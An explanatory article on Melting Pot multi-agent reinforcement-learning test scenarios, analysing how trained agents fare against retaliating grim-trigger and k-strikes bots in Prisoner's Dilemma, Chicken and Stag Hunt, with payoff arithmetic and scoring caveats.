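# How Agents Respond to Retaliating Bots in Melting Pot Test Scenarios

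## What a Melting Pot scenario tests, and why some of its bots retaliate

Melting Pot is a suite of test games for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) released the suite in 2021 and a much larger second version in 2022. It tests how well agents, once trained, cope with co-players they have never met. Some of those co-players are bots that cooperate until an agent wrongs them, then retaliate for one round, for a fixed time or for the rest of the game. An agent that meets such a bot may avoid wronging it, may escalate once the bot retaliates, or may carry on as before.

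### How a scenario works

Agents that train only with one another can adapt so closely to each other's habits that they fail with other agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) designed the tests in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* to expose this failure, and defined a scenario as a substrate plus a background population.

The substrate is the physical part of the game, made up of the map, the objects on it, and the rules for movement and rewards. The background population is a set of bots, which are neural networks the designers trained in advance, some of them steered by a short script. A scenario is a substrate with bots in some of its player slots. The agents being evaluated, called focal agents, fill the remaining slots.

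Developers may train focal agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the test bots. Within that limit, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes training as "anything goes". By the time of the test, an agent therefore knows the map and the rules well, and only the bots are new to it.

The agent's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, stay frozen during the test, so a bot's retaliation cannot change its policy. The agent can still react to retaliation, because its policy takes in everything it has seen and done so far in the episode. The baseline agents in both papers carry this information forward in a recurrent memory. An agent can therefore change its behaviour after a bot retaliates, but only if training has already given it a policy that responds in that way.

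Scenarios also differ in whether the focal agents or the bots are in the majority. Leibo and colleagues explain why with the example of a self-driving car maker, who cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In visitor mode the bots outnumber the focal agents. One such scenario places a single focal agent among seven bots that all retaliate after one offence. In resident mode the focal agents outnumber the bots. In a game called Clean Up, for example, six focal agents share a polluted river with one bot that helps to clean it only while at least two others are cleaning. Two-player games have one player of each kind, an even split that the 2021 paper calls "half-and-half".

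Melting Pot's main score is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the focal agents:

$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i R_i$$

Here N is the number of players, m is the number of focal agents among them, and R_i is player i's expected total reward over an episode. The indicator c_i is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a bot, so the sum excludes the bots' rewards.

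Rewards vary in size from game to game, so both papers rescale the return to run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random. The best is usually an "exploiter", an agent that the designers trained directly on the test scenario, deliberately breaking their own rule to get a rough upper bound. But Agapiou and colleagues list more than a dozen scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so a high rescaled score in those scenarios means little.

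### An episode of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Many of the retaliating bots appear in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. In Melting Pot 2.0 each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

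When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its choice on what the other did before. Grim trigger, the harshest well-known strategy of this kind, cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Among Melting Pot's grim-trigger bots, a hair-trigger bot switches permanently to defection after its partner defects once, and a k-strikes bot does so after k defections. Tit-for-tat is milder. It starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, so a partner that returns to cooperating gets cooperation back.

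Much of the fame of strategies like these comes from tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which researchers submitted strategies to play against one another. Leibo and colleagues consider such competitions forerunners of their method, because an entry had to do well against strategies its author had not written.

In Melting Pot's two-player *Prisoners Dilemma in the matrix: Repeated*, players choose between cooperating and defecting by walking around a map and picking up green items for cooperation or red items for defection. Either player can then fire a beam at the other to settle the encounter, and the mix of items each player is carrying determines how strongly it cooperates or defects. Because each player starts with one item of each colour, neither can fully cooperate or fully defect. Two players who have each added four green items, for example, earn about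 2.8 points apiece instead of the 3 they would earn for full cooperation. After the encounter, both players disappear for five game steps, return with their starting items, and begin collecting again. An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps and then ends at a random moment, and trained agents usually have more than 50 encounters in that time.

Suppose the partner is a hair-trigger bot, there are exactly 50 encounters, and every choice is pure cooperation or pure defection. A focal agent that cooperates throughout earns 150 points. If it cooperates nine times and defects on the tenth, it earns 5 points for that encounter instead of 3, but the bot then defects in all 40 remaining encounters. The agent can earn at most 1 point in each of those, by defecting as well, which brings its total to 72. If it goes back to cooperating, it earns nothing from them and finishes with 32. The defection gains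 the agent two points in the tenth encounter and loses it at least 80 over the last 40.

The agent gets no explicit signal when the bot changes its behaviour. It can see its own items but not its partner's, so it has to infer the change from which colour the bot is collecting or from encounters that have begun to yield low rewards. An agent that uses neither clue cannot distinguish a partner that has begun retaliating from one that still cooperates.

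### What retaliation adds to the test

The same substrate has a scenario in which the partner nearly always cooperates, whatever the focal agent does. Agapiou and colleagues write that the optimal strategy there is to defect every time. By the arithmetic above, defecting would earn the agent 250 points, against 150 for cooperating, and leave the bot with nothing. The score leaves out the bot's losses, so an agent that ruthlessly exploits a harmless partner is rated as playing very well.

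A retaliating bot makes the focal agent's score depend on how the agent treats its partner, even though the map, the payoffs and the scoring formula stay the same. The score still counts only the agent's own points and not the harm to the bot, but when the agent harms the bot, the bot retaliates and the agent loses points.

How clearly the score reflects a provocation (any act that meets the bot's condition for retaliating) depends on the mode. With one focal agent, the score is that agent's own return, so the effect of a provocation isn't averaged with other agents' results. In resident mode, the focal agents may interact mostly with each other. Agapiou and colleagues make this point about a scenario with seven focal agents and one bot, where most of the return depends on how well the seven cooperate among themselves. A low average there may have little to do with the bot.

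### Avoidance, escalation, indifference

A sanction here means what the bot does once provoked. An agent can respond by provoking the bot less (avoidance), by harming it more even though this also hurts the agent (escalation), or by behaving as before (indifference).

An agent's own loss matters in the definition of escalation. Once a grim-trigger bot has begun to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's best reply is to defect too, which earns it 1 point instead of 0, so an agent that defects may just be trying to maximize its own score. The game of Chicken makes escalation easier to distinguish from self-interest. Each player chooses "hawk" or "dove", and a dove facing a hawk gets 2 points while the hawk gets 5. If both play hawk, both get 0. An agent that keeps playing hawk against a bot that has switched to hawk for good gives up 2 points each time and deprives the bot of 5. That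 looks much more like escalation, although an agent that had never noticed the switch would act in the same way.

Avoidance only works against a hair-trigger bot if it starts before the first defection, because the bot never forgives. With a tit-for-tat bot, an agent that has already defected can restore cooperation by holding back. An agent that never defects on anyone will get a perfect record against both bots, even though it isn't specifically avoiding retaliation.

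None of these three terms comes from Melting Pot's designers, who score agents by return. In their notes on each scenario, they identify the strategy that earns the most. For the hair-trigger bot, they advise cooperating, because an agent cannot tell beforehand what a defection will set off. Their concern is that an agent will probe a stranger for weakness and lose by it. When they write about aggression, as in the Territory games, where players compete for walls, the bots are the aggressors and the focal agents have to defend themselves or flee.

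Treating the retaliation scenarios as tests of provocation is therefore an interpretation. It has some support, since these bots start out cooperative and retaliate after an act that costs them points. But an agent may defect out of habit, because everyone it trained with did. The designers also expect a good agent to defect at times. They recommend cooperating first and retaliating if the partner defects, and one of their bots exploits the focal agent until the agent punishes it. Counting every defection as aggression would penalize an agent that handles that bot correctly. The return alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, though the designers also suggest secondary measures, including the bots' own return.

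### Which Melting Pot

Results from the two versions of the suite are not interchangeable. Version 2.0.0 replaced every substrate, scenario and bot in version 1.0.0, according to the release notes in *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The index lists 16 July 2021 as the release date of version 1.0.0 and 26 November 2022 as that of version 2.0.0. In 2023, Agapiou and colleagues revised the report that accompanies version 2.0.0.

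The differences between the 2021 and 2022 versions matter a lot for retaliation. The 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma had eight players and gave a lone defector 4 points instead of 5. The loser of an encounter dropped out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, which left room for about four rounds. A bot that never forgives has far fewer chances to retaliate in four rounds than in 50. Episodes in 2021 also ended at a known time, so an agent could cooperate until just before the end and then defect safely, as Leibo and colleagues point out for the grim-trigger bots in their version of Chicken. The random ending in the 2022 version makes that defection much harder to time.

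The 2021 paper describes about 85 scenarios. Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* page now lists more than 256, on over 50 substrates, and the company plans further extensions in the coming years. The last substantial batch came in June 2024, when version 2.3.0 added the scenarios and bots from a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference. One of the contest's Clean Up scenarios had mistakenly used a "nice" variant of a sanctioning bot instead of the plain one. Version 2.4.0 corrected this in December 2024, so the contest results for that scenario come from play against a different bot from the one in the current code.

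Version 2.4.0 was still the newest release on the Ecosyste.ms list in spring 2026. The repository was open and in use in August 2025, but automated accounts had submitted 43 of the 44 code changes proposed over the previous year, which suggests maintenance more than work on new scenarios.

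## How a retaliating bot is built and what sets it off

A grim-trigger bot has to walk around a map, find items of the right colour, fire a beam at its partner and count its partner's defections. It is hard to write a single reward function that produces all of this. Melting Pot therefore uses a "puppet", which combines a neural network that controls the bot's movements with a short script that sets the network's goal.

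### The network and the script

The network receives an image of the bot's surroundings and a goal. Agapiou and colleagues encode the goal as a one-hot vector g, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the active goal. The network turns this into an embedding e(g), a list of learned numbers, and feeds it into its recurrent memory. It then computes several policies, each of which assigns a probability to every action a given the observation x, and blends them:

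$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z(e)\,\pi_z(a \mid x)$$

The weights α_z add up to 1 and depend on the goal. The network learns during training which blend of policies serves each goal, and the designers do not assign one policy to each goal.

In training, the goal switches at random intervals, and the network earns reward for following whichever goal is active. This helps prepare the network for retaliation, because a provoked bot has to switch goals mid-episode, at a moment that depends on its partner.

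The rewards for following goals are based on events in the substrate. Leibo and colleagues give the examples of a player eating an apple or hitting another player with a beam. An event can also depend on who was involved or where it happened. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, designers could reward the network for picking up green items under one goal and red items under another.

The script is a few lines of Python that run a particular behaviour when a particular event occurs. The papers' example is the Clean Up bot that cleans the river only while others are cleaning. A hair-trigger bot needs a similar rule to pursue green items until its partner defects, then red items until the episode ends. A k-strikes bot also needs a counter, and a tit-for-tat bot needs only a record of the last encounter.

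In this design, the bot doesn't learn when to retaliate or calculate whether retaliation increases its reward. A grim-trigger bot keeps defecting even when returning to cooperation would earn it more reward.

The two layers also use different information. The network acts on images, as the focal agents do, while the script can use substrate events, which contain what Leibo and colleagues call privileged information about the other players. So a bot may detect a defection reliably but respond to it clumsily.

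### How the designers check the bots

The designers run each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots whose behaviour is fixed, only some of which trained alongside it. If they trained the candidate to bring about a certain event, they check that it does and reject it if it doesn't. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same procedure for the bots in the NeurIPS 2023 contest.

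Like the focal agents, the bots must generalize to players they did not train with. To prepare them, the designers included some training partners that were likely to behave as focal agents would. In a rock-paper-scissors game, for example, they trained specialists in each move alongside "free" bots that learned from the game's ordinary rewards.

Watching a bot for 10 to 30 episodes will expose one that usually fails, but can miss one that fails occasionally. A bot that malfunctioned in one episode out of 20 would pass a 10-episode check about 60% of the time and a 30-episode check about 21%. The criterion the designers describe also concerns the network's goals more than the script's timing. The designers don't report how often a finished grim-trigger bot retaliates without a defection, or fails to retaliate after one.

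### How items become a choice

When a beam hits, the game converts each player's inventory, the items it is carrying, into a strategy. If ρ_i is the number of items of type i, the strategy gives that type the weight

$$v_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}$$

The player who fires becomes the "row" player and the one who is hit becomes the "column" player. The row player's reward is

$$r_{\text{row}} = v_{\text{row}}^{T} A\, v_{\text{col}}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

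where A holds the payoffs of the 2022 Prisoner's Dilemma, with cooperation first and defection second. Because the game is symmetric, it makes no difference to the rewards who fired. The game doesn't draw a move at random from the weights, either. It pays each player the average that such a draw would give.

Suppose two players each pick up five green items. With its starting items, each now carries six green and one red, and so plays "defect" with a weight of 1/7. Each earns

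$$3\cdot\tfrac{36}{49} + 0\cdot\tfrac{6}{49} + 5\cdot\tfrac{6}{49} + 1\cdot\tfrac{1}{49} = \tfrac{139}{49} \approx 2.84$$

Some of the bots in the two-player version of Chicken aim to collect five or seven items before they interact. Collecting seven would reduce the weight of the other choice to 1/9.

At the other extreme, a player can fire after collecting almost nothing. *The Matrix*, the documentation for an independent port of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma to the PettingZoo programming interface, states that no encounter can take place until both players have picked up at least one item since the last encounter. If the original game works the same way, the least committed cooperator carries two green items and one red, and the least committed defector carries one green and two red.

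The table shows what several inventories would earn against a bot that has picked up five green items.

| Items the agent picks up | Agent's weight on "defect" | Agent's points | Bot's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 green | 1/7 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| 1 green | 1/3 | 3.19 | 2.24 |
| 1 green, 1 red | 1/2 | 3.50 | 1.71 |
| 1 red | 2/3 | 3.81 | 1.19 |
| 5 red | 6/7 | 4.16 | 0.59 |

The agent's points rise and the bot's fall with each row down the table, and no row clearly marks where cooperation ends. An agent that picks up a single green item and fires at once has arguably cooperated, but the bot gets 0.6 points less than it would with a fully committed partner, and the agent gets a third of a point more. An agent in a hurry would look the same as one that cheats slightly.

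### What counts as a defection

The script has to set a threshold on this scale, but the written descriptions don't define it. A bot is described as switching after a co-player "defects" or after "encountering a hawk", and Agapiou and colleagues attach no number to either phrase. Confirming the threshold would require checking the scripts and scenario configuration files in Google DeepMind's public repository.

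The simplest rule would count an inventory with more red than green as a defection. An agent that had picked up only one item would then have defected if the item was red and cooperated if it was green. The script would also need a rule for ties, such as when an agent has two of each.

A stricter rule might count any red item the agent picked up. The bot would then punish an agent that had collected ten green items and walked over one red item by mistake, even though the agent's weight on "defect" would be 2/13, barely more than the 1/7 in the first row of the table.

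The script could also react to the bot's own points, but those depend partly on what the bot is carrying. An agent that picks up a single red item leaves the bot with 1.19 points if the bot has collected five green items, and with 1.44 if it has collected only one. With a cut-off between those figures, the same act would provoke the bot in one encounter but not in the other.

Researchers counting provocations need to know which rule the script uses. If they count every majority-red inventory as a defection but the script has a lower threshold, bots will seem to retaliate for no reason. If the script's threshold is higher, researchers will record defections that went unanswered and may conclude that the bot is broken.

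Each bot retaliates after a fixed number of defections, which is one, two or three in mixed groups. Nothing in the descriptions suggests that old defections expire, so two defections 40 encounters apart should set off a two-strikes bot just as two in a row would. In the eight-player games, a bot's count apparently combines defections by all its partners, since Leibo and colleagues describe the 2021 bots as cooperating until "their partners" have defected on them twice.

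The note on the mixed group seems to contain a mistake. For two-strikes bots in the eight-player version of Chicken, Agapiou and colleagues say that the agent can play hawk once against each bot and must then stick to dove. For the mixed group, they say that it can play hawk k times against a bot with a limit of k. But by their own definition the kth hawk sets off the retaliation, so the agent can play hawk only k − 1 times without setting it off.

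All of these triggers concern what happens in an encounter, but an agent can harm its partner in other ways. In the PettingZoo port, three hits from a beam destroy an item, so an agent could shoot the green items before the bot reached them. It could also deny the bot any points by keeping away from it or picking up nothing. As the designers describe the bots, none of this would count as a defection, so an agent may treat its partner badly without ever provoking it.

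### Provocation by accident

An agent can also defect without a policy of defecting. Suppose it picks up a red item by walking over it on the way to a group of green ones, and the bot fires at that moment. The agent then plays "defect" with a weight of 2/3 in an encounter it did not start. Under a rule that compares colours, this counts as provoking the bot.

Small error rates matter a great deal when a bot never returns to cooperating after it starts retaliating. If an agent means to cooperate but its play counts as defection in 2% of encounters, independently each time, it has a 64% chance of setting off a hair-trigger bot over 50 encounters. The chance is 26% with a two-strikes bot and 8% with a three-strikes bot. Retaliation by a hair-trigger bot is therefore weak evidence that the agent tried to exploit its partner. Repeated provocation of the more tolerant bots is better evidence, and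 so is an inventory full of red items.

In the 2021 version's Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, players started with empty inventories, so a single red item picked up by accident amounted to complete defection if the player held nothing else. The winner of an encounter also kept its items, while the loser's inventory went back to zero. An agent that had exploited one cooperative bot therefore carried its red items into its next encounter and could provoke another bot without collecting anything more. In the 2022 version, both inventories reset after every encounter, so the agent starts afresh each time and the bot doesn't carry green items into its retaliation.

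In the eight-player games, bots can also provoke one another, whatever the focal agent does. Once provoked, the 2021 grim-trigger bots defect on every player, including other bots, and not just on the one that provoked them. Leibo and colleagues describe the result as a "wave of recrimination" that soon has every bot defecting. One provocation by the focal agent can start the wave, but so could a mistake by one of the bots. When an agent meets general defection, researchers therefore have to trace the first defection before they can attribute the wave to the agent. The two-player games avoid this problem because the bot has only one partner.

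### When a bot departs from its script

Bots make mistakes. Both papers qualify their descriptions of the bots, which "mostly" play one move, "typically" cooperate, or "attempt" to retaliate. According to the 2021 notes, even the unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma collect red items, though rarely. In Bach or Stravinsky, a game where two players with different tastes try to match each other's choice, Agapiou and colleagues call a bot trained to repeat its partner's last choice an "imperfectly copying" partner.

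Some of these failures happen because the network chooses actions by probability, so a bot pursuing green items can still step on a red one. Others come from the map, where green items often run out when many players in the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma collect them at the same time. A bot with a cooperative goal may then have few left to collect. This should matter less in the two-player game. According to *The Matrix*, used-up items return immediately whenever all players are off the map together, and with only two players that happens after every encounter.

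The focal agent's speed also matters. A bot may aim to collect five items first, but the focal agent can fire as soon as both players have one. If it does, a cooperative bot has a weight of 1/3 on "defect" instead of 1/7, and a retaliating bot has a weight of 2/3 instead of 6/7. Firing early makes the bot less cooperative before a provocation and less severe after it, so two agents that provoke the same bot equally often can receive quite different sanctions.

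### What the agent can see of its partner

An agent's best chance of noticing retaliation early is to watch which colour the bot collects, but the agent can see only the squares near it. In most Melting Pot games, a player sees 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows ahead of it and one behind. The port of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player an image of 40 by 40 pixels. At Melting Pot's usual eight pixels per square, that shows five by five squares of a 15 by 23 map, or about 7% of it. An agent would have to follow the bot closely to see what it was collecting, which would leave less time to collect its own items.

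After an encounter, the agent's points are much more informative. If p is the agent's weight on "defect" and q is the bot's, the payoff formula reduces to r = 3 + 2p − 3q − pq. The agent knows p from its own items, which leaves the bot's weight as the only unknown:

$$q = \frac{3 + 2p - r}{3 + p}$$

If an agent has collected five green items in each of two encounters, and the bot's weight on "defect" rises from 1/7 in the first to 6/7 in the second, the agent earns 2.84 points and then 0.59. In principle, the agent could work out the bot's two weights exactly from these rewards, without seeing the bot's inventory.

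Whether a trained agent can use this signal depends on which inputs its developers give it. Leibo and colleagues define a policy as acting on the history of observations and previous actions, without including rewards. Unless developers also supply the last reward as an input, the agent has to detect the change from the image. The port also provides an observation called "interaction inventories", with two numbers for each of the two players. Its name and shape suggest that it reports what both players were carrying when they met. An agent with this observation would not need to infer the bot's choice, so results from agents with and without it are hard to compare.

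Neither signal gives an agent advance warning. Even a two-strikes bot collects green items after the first defection exactly as it did before.

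## Bots that never forgive: grim triggers in Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt

Once set off, a grim-trigger bot never returns to cooperation, so a focal agent's score depends largely on whether it sets the bot off and how early. The loss from doing so differs a good deal between games. Melting Pot 2.0 uses these bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and Stag Hunt, where two players can hunt a stag together or each settle for a hare. Each game has a two-player version, called Repeated, and an eight-player version, called Arena. The bots appear in 15 scenarios across these versions. Agapiou and colleagues number the scenarios as follows, counting from 0 within each version of a game.

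| Game | Repeated, hair-trigger | Repeated, two-strikes | Arena, hair-trigger | Arena, two-strikes | Arena, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Most of the Arena scenarios have one focal agent and seven bots. The mixed groups in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt have three focal agents and five bots.

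Grim trigger is much older than Melting Pot. According to Surf Wiki's *Grim trigger*, Robert Axelrod called the strategy "Friedman" after a 1971 paper by James W. Friedman that uses the idea.

### The three payoff matrices

Each matrix below gives the row player's points. The first row and column stand for cooperating (dove in Chicken, stag in Stag Hunt), and the second for defecting (hawk or hare).

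$$A_{\text{PD}} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 5 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{Chicken}} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 5 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{Stag}} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

An agent that defects on a cooperating bot gains 2 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken but loses 2 in Stag Hunt. The bot loses 3 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 4 in Stag Hunt and only 1 in Chicken, where a dove that meets a hawk still gets 2.

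Provocation therefore means something different in Stag Hunt. Hare earns 2 points whatever the partner does, while stag earns 4 if the partner also chooses stag and nothing otherwise. A player trying to maximize its points should therefore choose hare whenever it thinks its partner is less than 50% likely to choose stag. An agent that plays hare against a willing partner is more likely to be distrustful than greedy. The designers' wording partly reflects this. They write that the bots in the Arena version of Stag Hunt "give up on trying to cooperate", whereas they describe the bots in the other two games as retaliating.

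### When one provocation pays

Suppose an agent values points in the next encounter at δ times the points in the current one, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Its partner is a hair-trigger bot, every choice is pure, and the encounters go on indefinitely. If the agent always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its discounted total is 3/(1 − δ). If it defects now, it gets 5 points, then at best 1 point per encounter from then on. Cooperation is at least as good when

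$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In Chicken, the agent's best reply to a bot that has switched to hawk is dove, which pays 2. The condition becomes

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The threshold is higher in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the retaliation is milder. An agent that responds well to it loses 1 point per encounter rather than 2, so the agent has to care more about the future for the threat to deter it. Stag Hunt has no threshold because the agent loses 2 points on the provocation and 2 more in each later encounter, so provoking the bot lowers the agent's total score at any value of δ.

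This δ applies per encounter, whereas the discount of 0.99 that Agapiou and colleagues used in training applies per game step. The test score is the undiscounted sum of rewards, so future rewards matter for as long as the episode is likely to continue.

An episode runs for 1,000 steps and then has a 10% chance of ending after each further 100, so it lasts about 2,000 steps on average. At 20 steps per encounter, an agent can still expect 45 more encounters just before each possible ending. Defecting at that point gains 2 points but loses an average of 90 in the Prisoner's Dilemma or 45 in Chicken. In the two-player games, an agent that knows it faces a hair-trigger bot should therefore expect to lose points by defecting at any time.

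### Fifty encounters with a hair-trigger bot

The shortest possible episode has about 50 encounters at that pace. The table gives the totals for three ways of playing each game. The first two columns of points assume pure choices. In the last column, both players collect five items of their chosen colour before every encounter, so their starting items dilute each choice.

| Game | Agent's play | Agent's points | Bot's points | Agent's points, five items each |
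|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates throughout | 150 | 150 | 142 |
| | Defects throughout | 54 | 49 | 73 |
| | Defects once, then cooperates | 5 | 245 | 33 |
| Chicken | Dove throughout | 150 | 150 | 153 |
| | Hawk once, then dove | 103 | 247 | 99 |
| | Hawk throughout | 5 | 2 | 49 |
| Stag Hunt | Stag throughout | 200 | 200 | 161 |
| | Hare throughout | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| | Hare once, then stag | 2 | 98 | 40 |

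Cooperating throughout is best in all three games, but the worst choice differs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst choice is to defect once and then return to cooperating. The agent gets 5 points in the first encounter and nothing in the other 49, while the bot gets 5 points in each of those 49. In Chicken, the worst choice is to keep defecting, which leaves the agent with 5 points in total. An agent that defects once and then cooperates gets 103.

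Diluted choices leave this order unchanged but narrow most of the gaps. An agent that plays hawk throughout gets 49 points instead of 5, because neither player is ever a complete hawk. Dilution also makes retaliation a stronger deterrent in Chicken. When each player holds five items, the threshold for δ falls from 2/3 to just under 1/2, about the same as the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Comparisons between the two games therefore depend on how many items the players tend to collect.

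### What the agent can still do after the trigger

Once a hair-trigger bot has switched, the agent can only choose the better of two replies, and the matrices determine what each reply reveals.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the agent's best reply and also does the bot more harm, cutting its points from 5 to 1. An agent that maximizes its own points, one that minimizes the bot's points and one that defects on everyone by habit will all behave identically.

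Stag Hunt is no more informative about harm, because a bot that has switched to hare gets 2 points whatever its partner does. The agent's choice between stag and hare therefore cannot hurt the bot, and playing hare only protects the agent's own 2 points.

The two motives lead to different choices only in Chicken, so it is the only one of the three games that can show whether an agent will escalate at a loss to itself after a grim trigger. An agent that plays hawk against a hawk for 49 encounters gives up 98 points and lowers the bot's score by 245.

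Holding out can also be a bargaining tactic. A partner that adapts might give way to a stubborn hawk, since it would get 2 points as a dove and nothing as a hawk. The agent would then earn 5 points per encounter instead of 2, which could make up for the points lost in a few earlier encounters. A grim-trigger bot will never give way, however, because its script doesn't respond to its own losses. Playing hawk a few times in a row after the switch could therefore be a reasonable attempt to make the bot yield, but that explanation becomes harder to believe as the losses mount.

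The amount at stake shrinks when the players are in a hurry. If p is the agent's weight on hawk and q is the bot's, the agent's points in Chicken are

$$r = 3 + 2p - q - 4pq$$

so each extra unit of weight on hawk is worth 2 − 4q points. Hawk stops paying once the bot's own weight on hawk exceeds 1/2. A bot that has added five red items to its starting pair has a weight of 6/7, and by playing hawk instead of dove with five items of its own, the agent loses about 1 point. A bot that the agent interrupts after one red item has a weight of 2/3. Hawk is still the worse reply, but with one item of its own the agent loses only about 0.2 points by choosing it. Researchers who want to know whether an agent will pay to harm a bot should therefore record both inventories, because the price can be ten times lower than the matrix suggests.

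### Is it foolish to provoke a stranger?

The totals above are for an agent that knows what kind of bot it has met. An agent in a test doesn't know this, so Agapiou and colleagues recommend that it cooperate in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

How good that advice is depends on how the strangers behave. Suppose every partner is either a hair-trigger bot or a harmless one that always cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects throughout gets 250 points from a harmless bot, 100 more than by cooperating. Against a hair-trigger bot it gets 54, which is 96 fewer than by cooperating. Defection therefore earns more on average if at least 49% of partners are harmless. In Chicken, an agent can back down after the bot switches to defection and still earn about 100 points, so the threshold is lower, at about a third.

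An agent can't learn these proportions from the rules. Melting Pot contains both kinds of bot, and developers aren't allowed to train on either. Defecting against a hair-trigger bot may therefore be a sensible gamble that failed, which makes it poor evidence of recklessness. This doesn't apply to Stag Hunt, where an agent gains nothing by playing hare with a harmless partner.

### Bots that allow a defection or two

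A k-strikes bot lets an agent defect k − 1 times without punishment. Against a two-strikes bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, an agent that defects once and otherwise cooperates gets 152 points over 50 encounters, compared with 150 for always cooperating. Against a three-strikes bot, it could defect twice and get 154.

These gains are much smaller than the possible loss. If the bot is a hair-trigger one, an agent that defects just once, in the opening encounter of the Prisoner's Dilemma, loses 96 points. An agent that is sure its partner is one of the two kinds and plans to defect only once should do so only if it puts the chance of a hair-trigger bot at about 2% or less. In Chicken, the limit is about 4%.

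A two-strikes bot can also mislead an agent that tries to learn from experience. After one defection the bot keeps cooperating, exactly as a harmless bot would. If the agent concludes that it can exploit the bot and defects again, the bot permanently stops cooperating. An agent that defects throughout the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 58 points against this bot, only 4 more than against a hair-trigger bot. The extra strike helps much more when an agent means to cooperate but defects once by mistake, because a hair-trigger bot's response to that mistake would deprive the agent of most of its score.

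In Stag Hunt, using the free strike lowers the agent's score by 2 points, so the bot's tolerance only helps an agent that defects by mistake. An agent that provokes a two-strikes bot has defected twice and lost points both times, so it has probably misjudged its partner or never learned to play stag.

### Seven bots that remember separately

In Arena, an agent can provoke one bot and still have six others to play with. How much this weakens the deterrent depends on whether each bot retaliates only against the player that provoked it. Suppose for now that it does.

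An agent that defects on everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 5 points from its first encounter with each bot and 1 point from every later one. If it meets all seven, its total after n encounters is 7 × 5 + (n − 7), or n + 28. A cooperator's total is 3n. The two are equal at n = 14, when the agent has met each bot twice on average. If it meets bots at random, it will meet some repeatedly before it meets others, and the break-even point drops to about 12 encounters.

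An Arena episode may not last much longer than that. Both players leave the map for 50 steps after each encounter, compared with 5 in the two-player game. If an agent needs about 15 steps to collect items and find a partner, it will have roughly 15 encounters in the shortest episodes and 30 in an average one. After 15 encounters, a constant defector has at most 43 points and a cooperator has 45. After 30, the defector has at most 58 and the cooperator has 90.

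In Chicken, the deterrent may fail altogether in a short episode. An agent that plays hawk once against each bot and dove from then on has 2n + 21 points after n encounters. It would lead an agent that always plays dove by 51 points to 45 after 15 encounters, draw level after 21, and trail by 81 to 90 after 30. To follow this strategy, the agent must recognize bots it has already met. Agapiou and colleagues say of another matrix game, Pure Coordination, that its players all look the same "in this case", which suggests that players in the other games can tell one another apart.

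The discount thresholds rise for the same reason. If an agent has only a one-in-seven chance in each later encounter of meeting the bot it wronged, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 7/8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 2/3 to 14/15 in Chicken.

Free defections are also worth more in Arena than in the two-player Repeated game. In Arena, an agent can defect once against each of seven two-strikes bots and add 14 points to the 45 it would earn by cooperating for 15 encounters. This raises its score by nearly a third, compared with about 1% in Repeated. The designers' description of these bots as "allowing for more forgiving exploration of their exploitability" fits Arena much better than Repeated.

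A shortage of green items may further tempt the agent to defect. Agapiou and colleagues point out that in the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma scenario with unconditional cooperators, an agent finds it hard to score well by cooperating once the green items run out. Grim-trigger bots also collect green items until someone provokes them, so the same shortage is likely in their scenario.

Separate memories would also delay the sanction. The agent would face no retaliation until it met the same bot again, which would take seven encounters on average, or about 450 steps. By then it might have provoked several other bots, with no evidence that any of them would retaliate.

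### Whether retaliation spreads

All of this changes if a provoked bot defects on everyone, because it will then provoke other bots into doing the same. The descriptions by Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the bots in Melting Pot 2.0 behave this way. A bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects in all later encounters if "a coplayer" defects on it, and one in Stag Hunt does the same if "any partner" plays hare. The descriptions include no exception for partners that did not provoke the bot.

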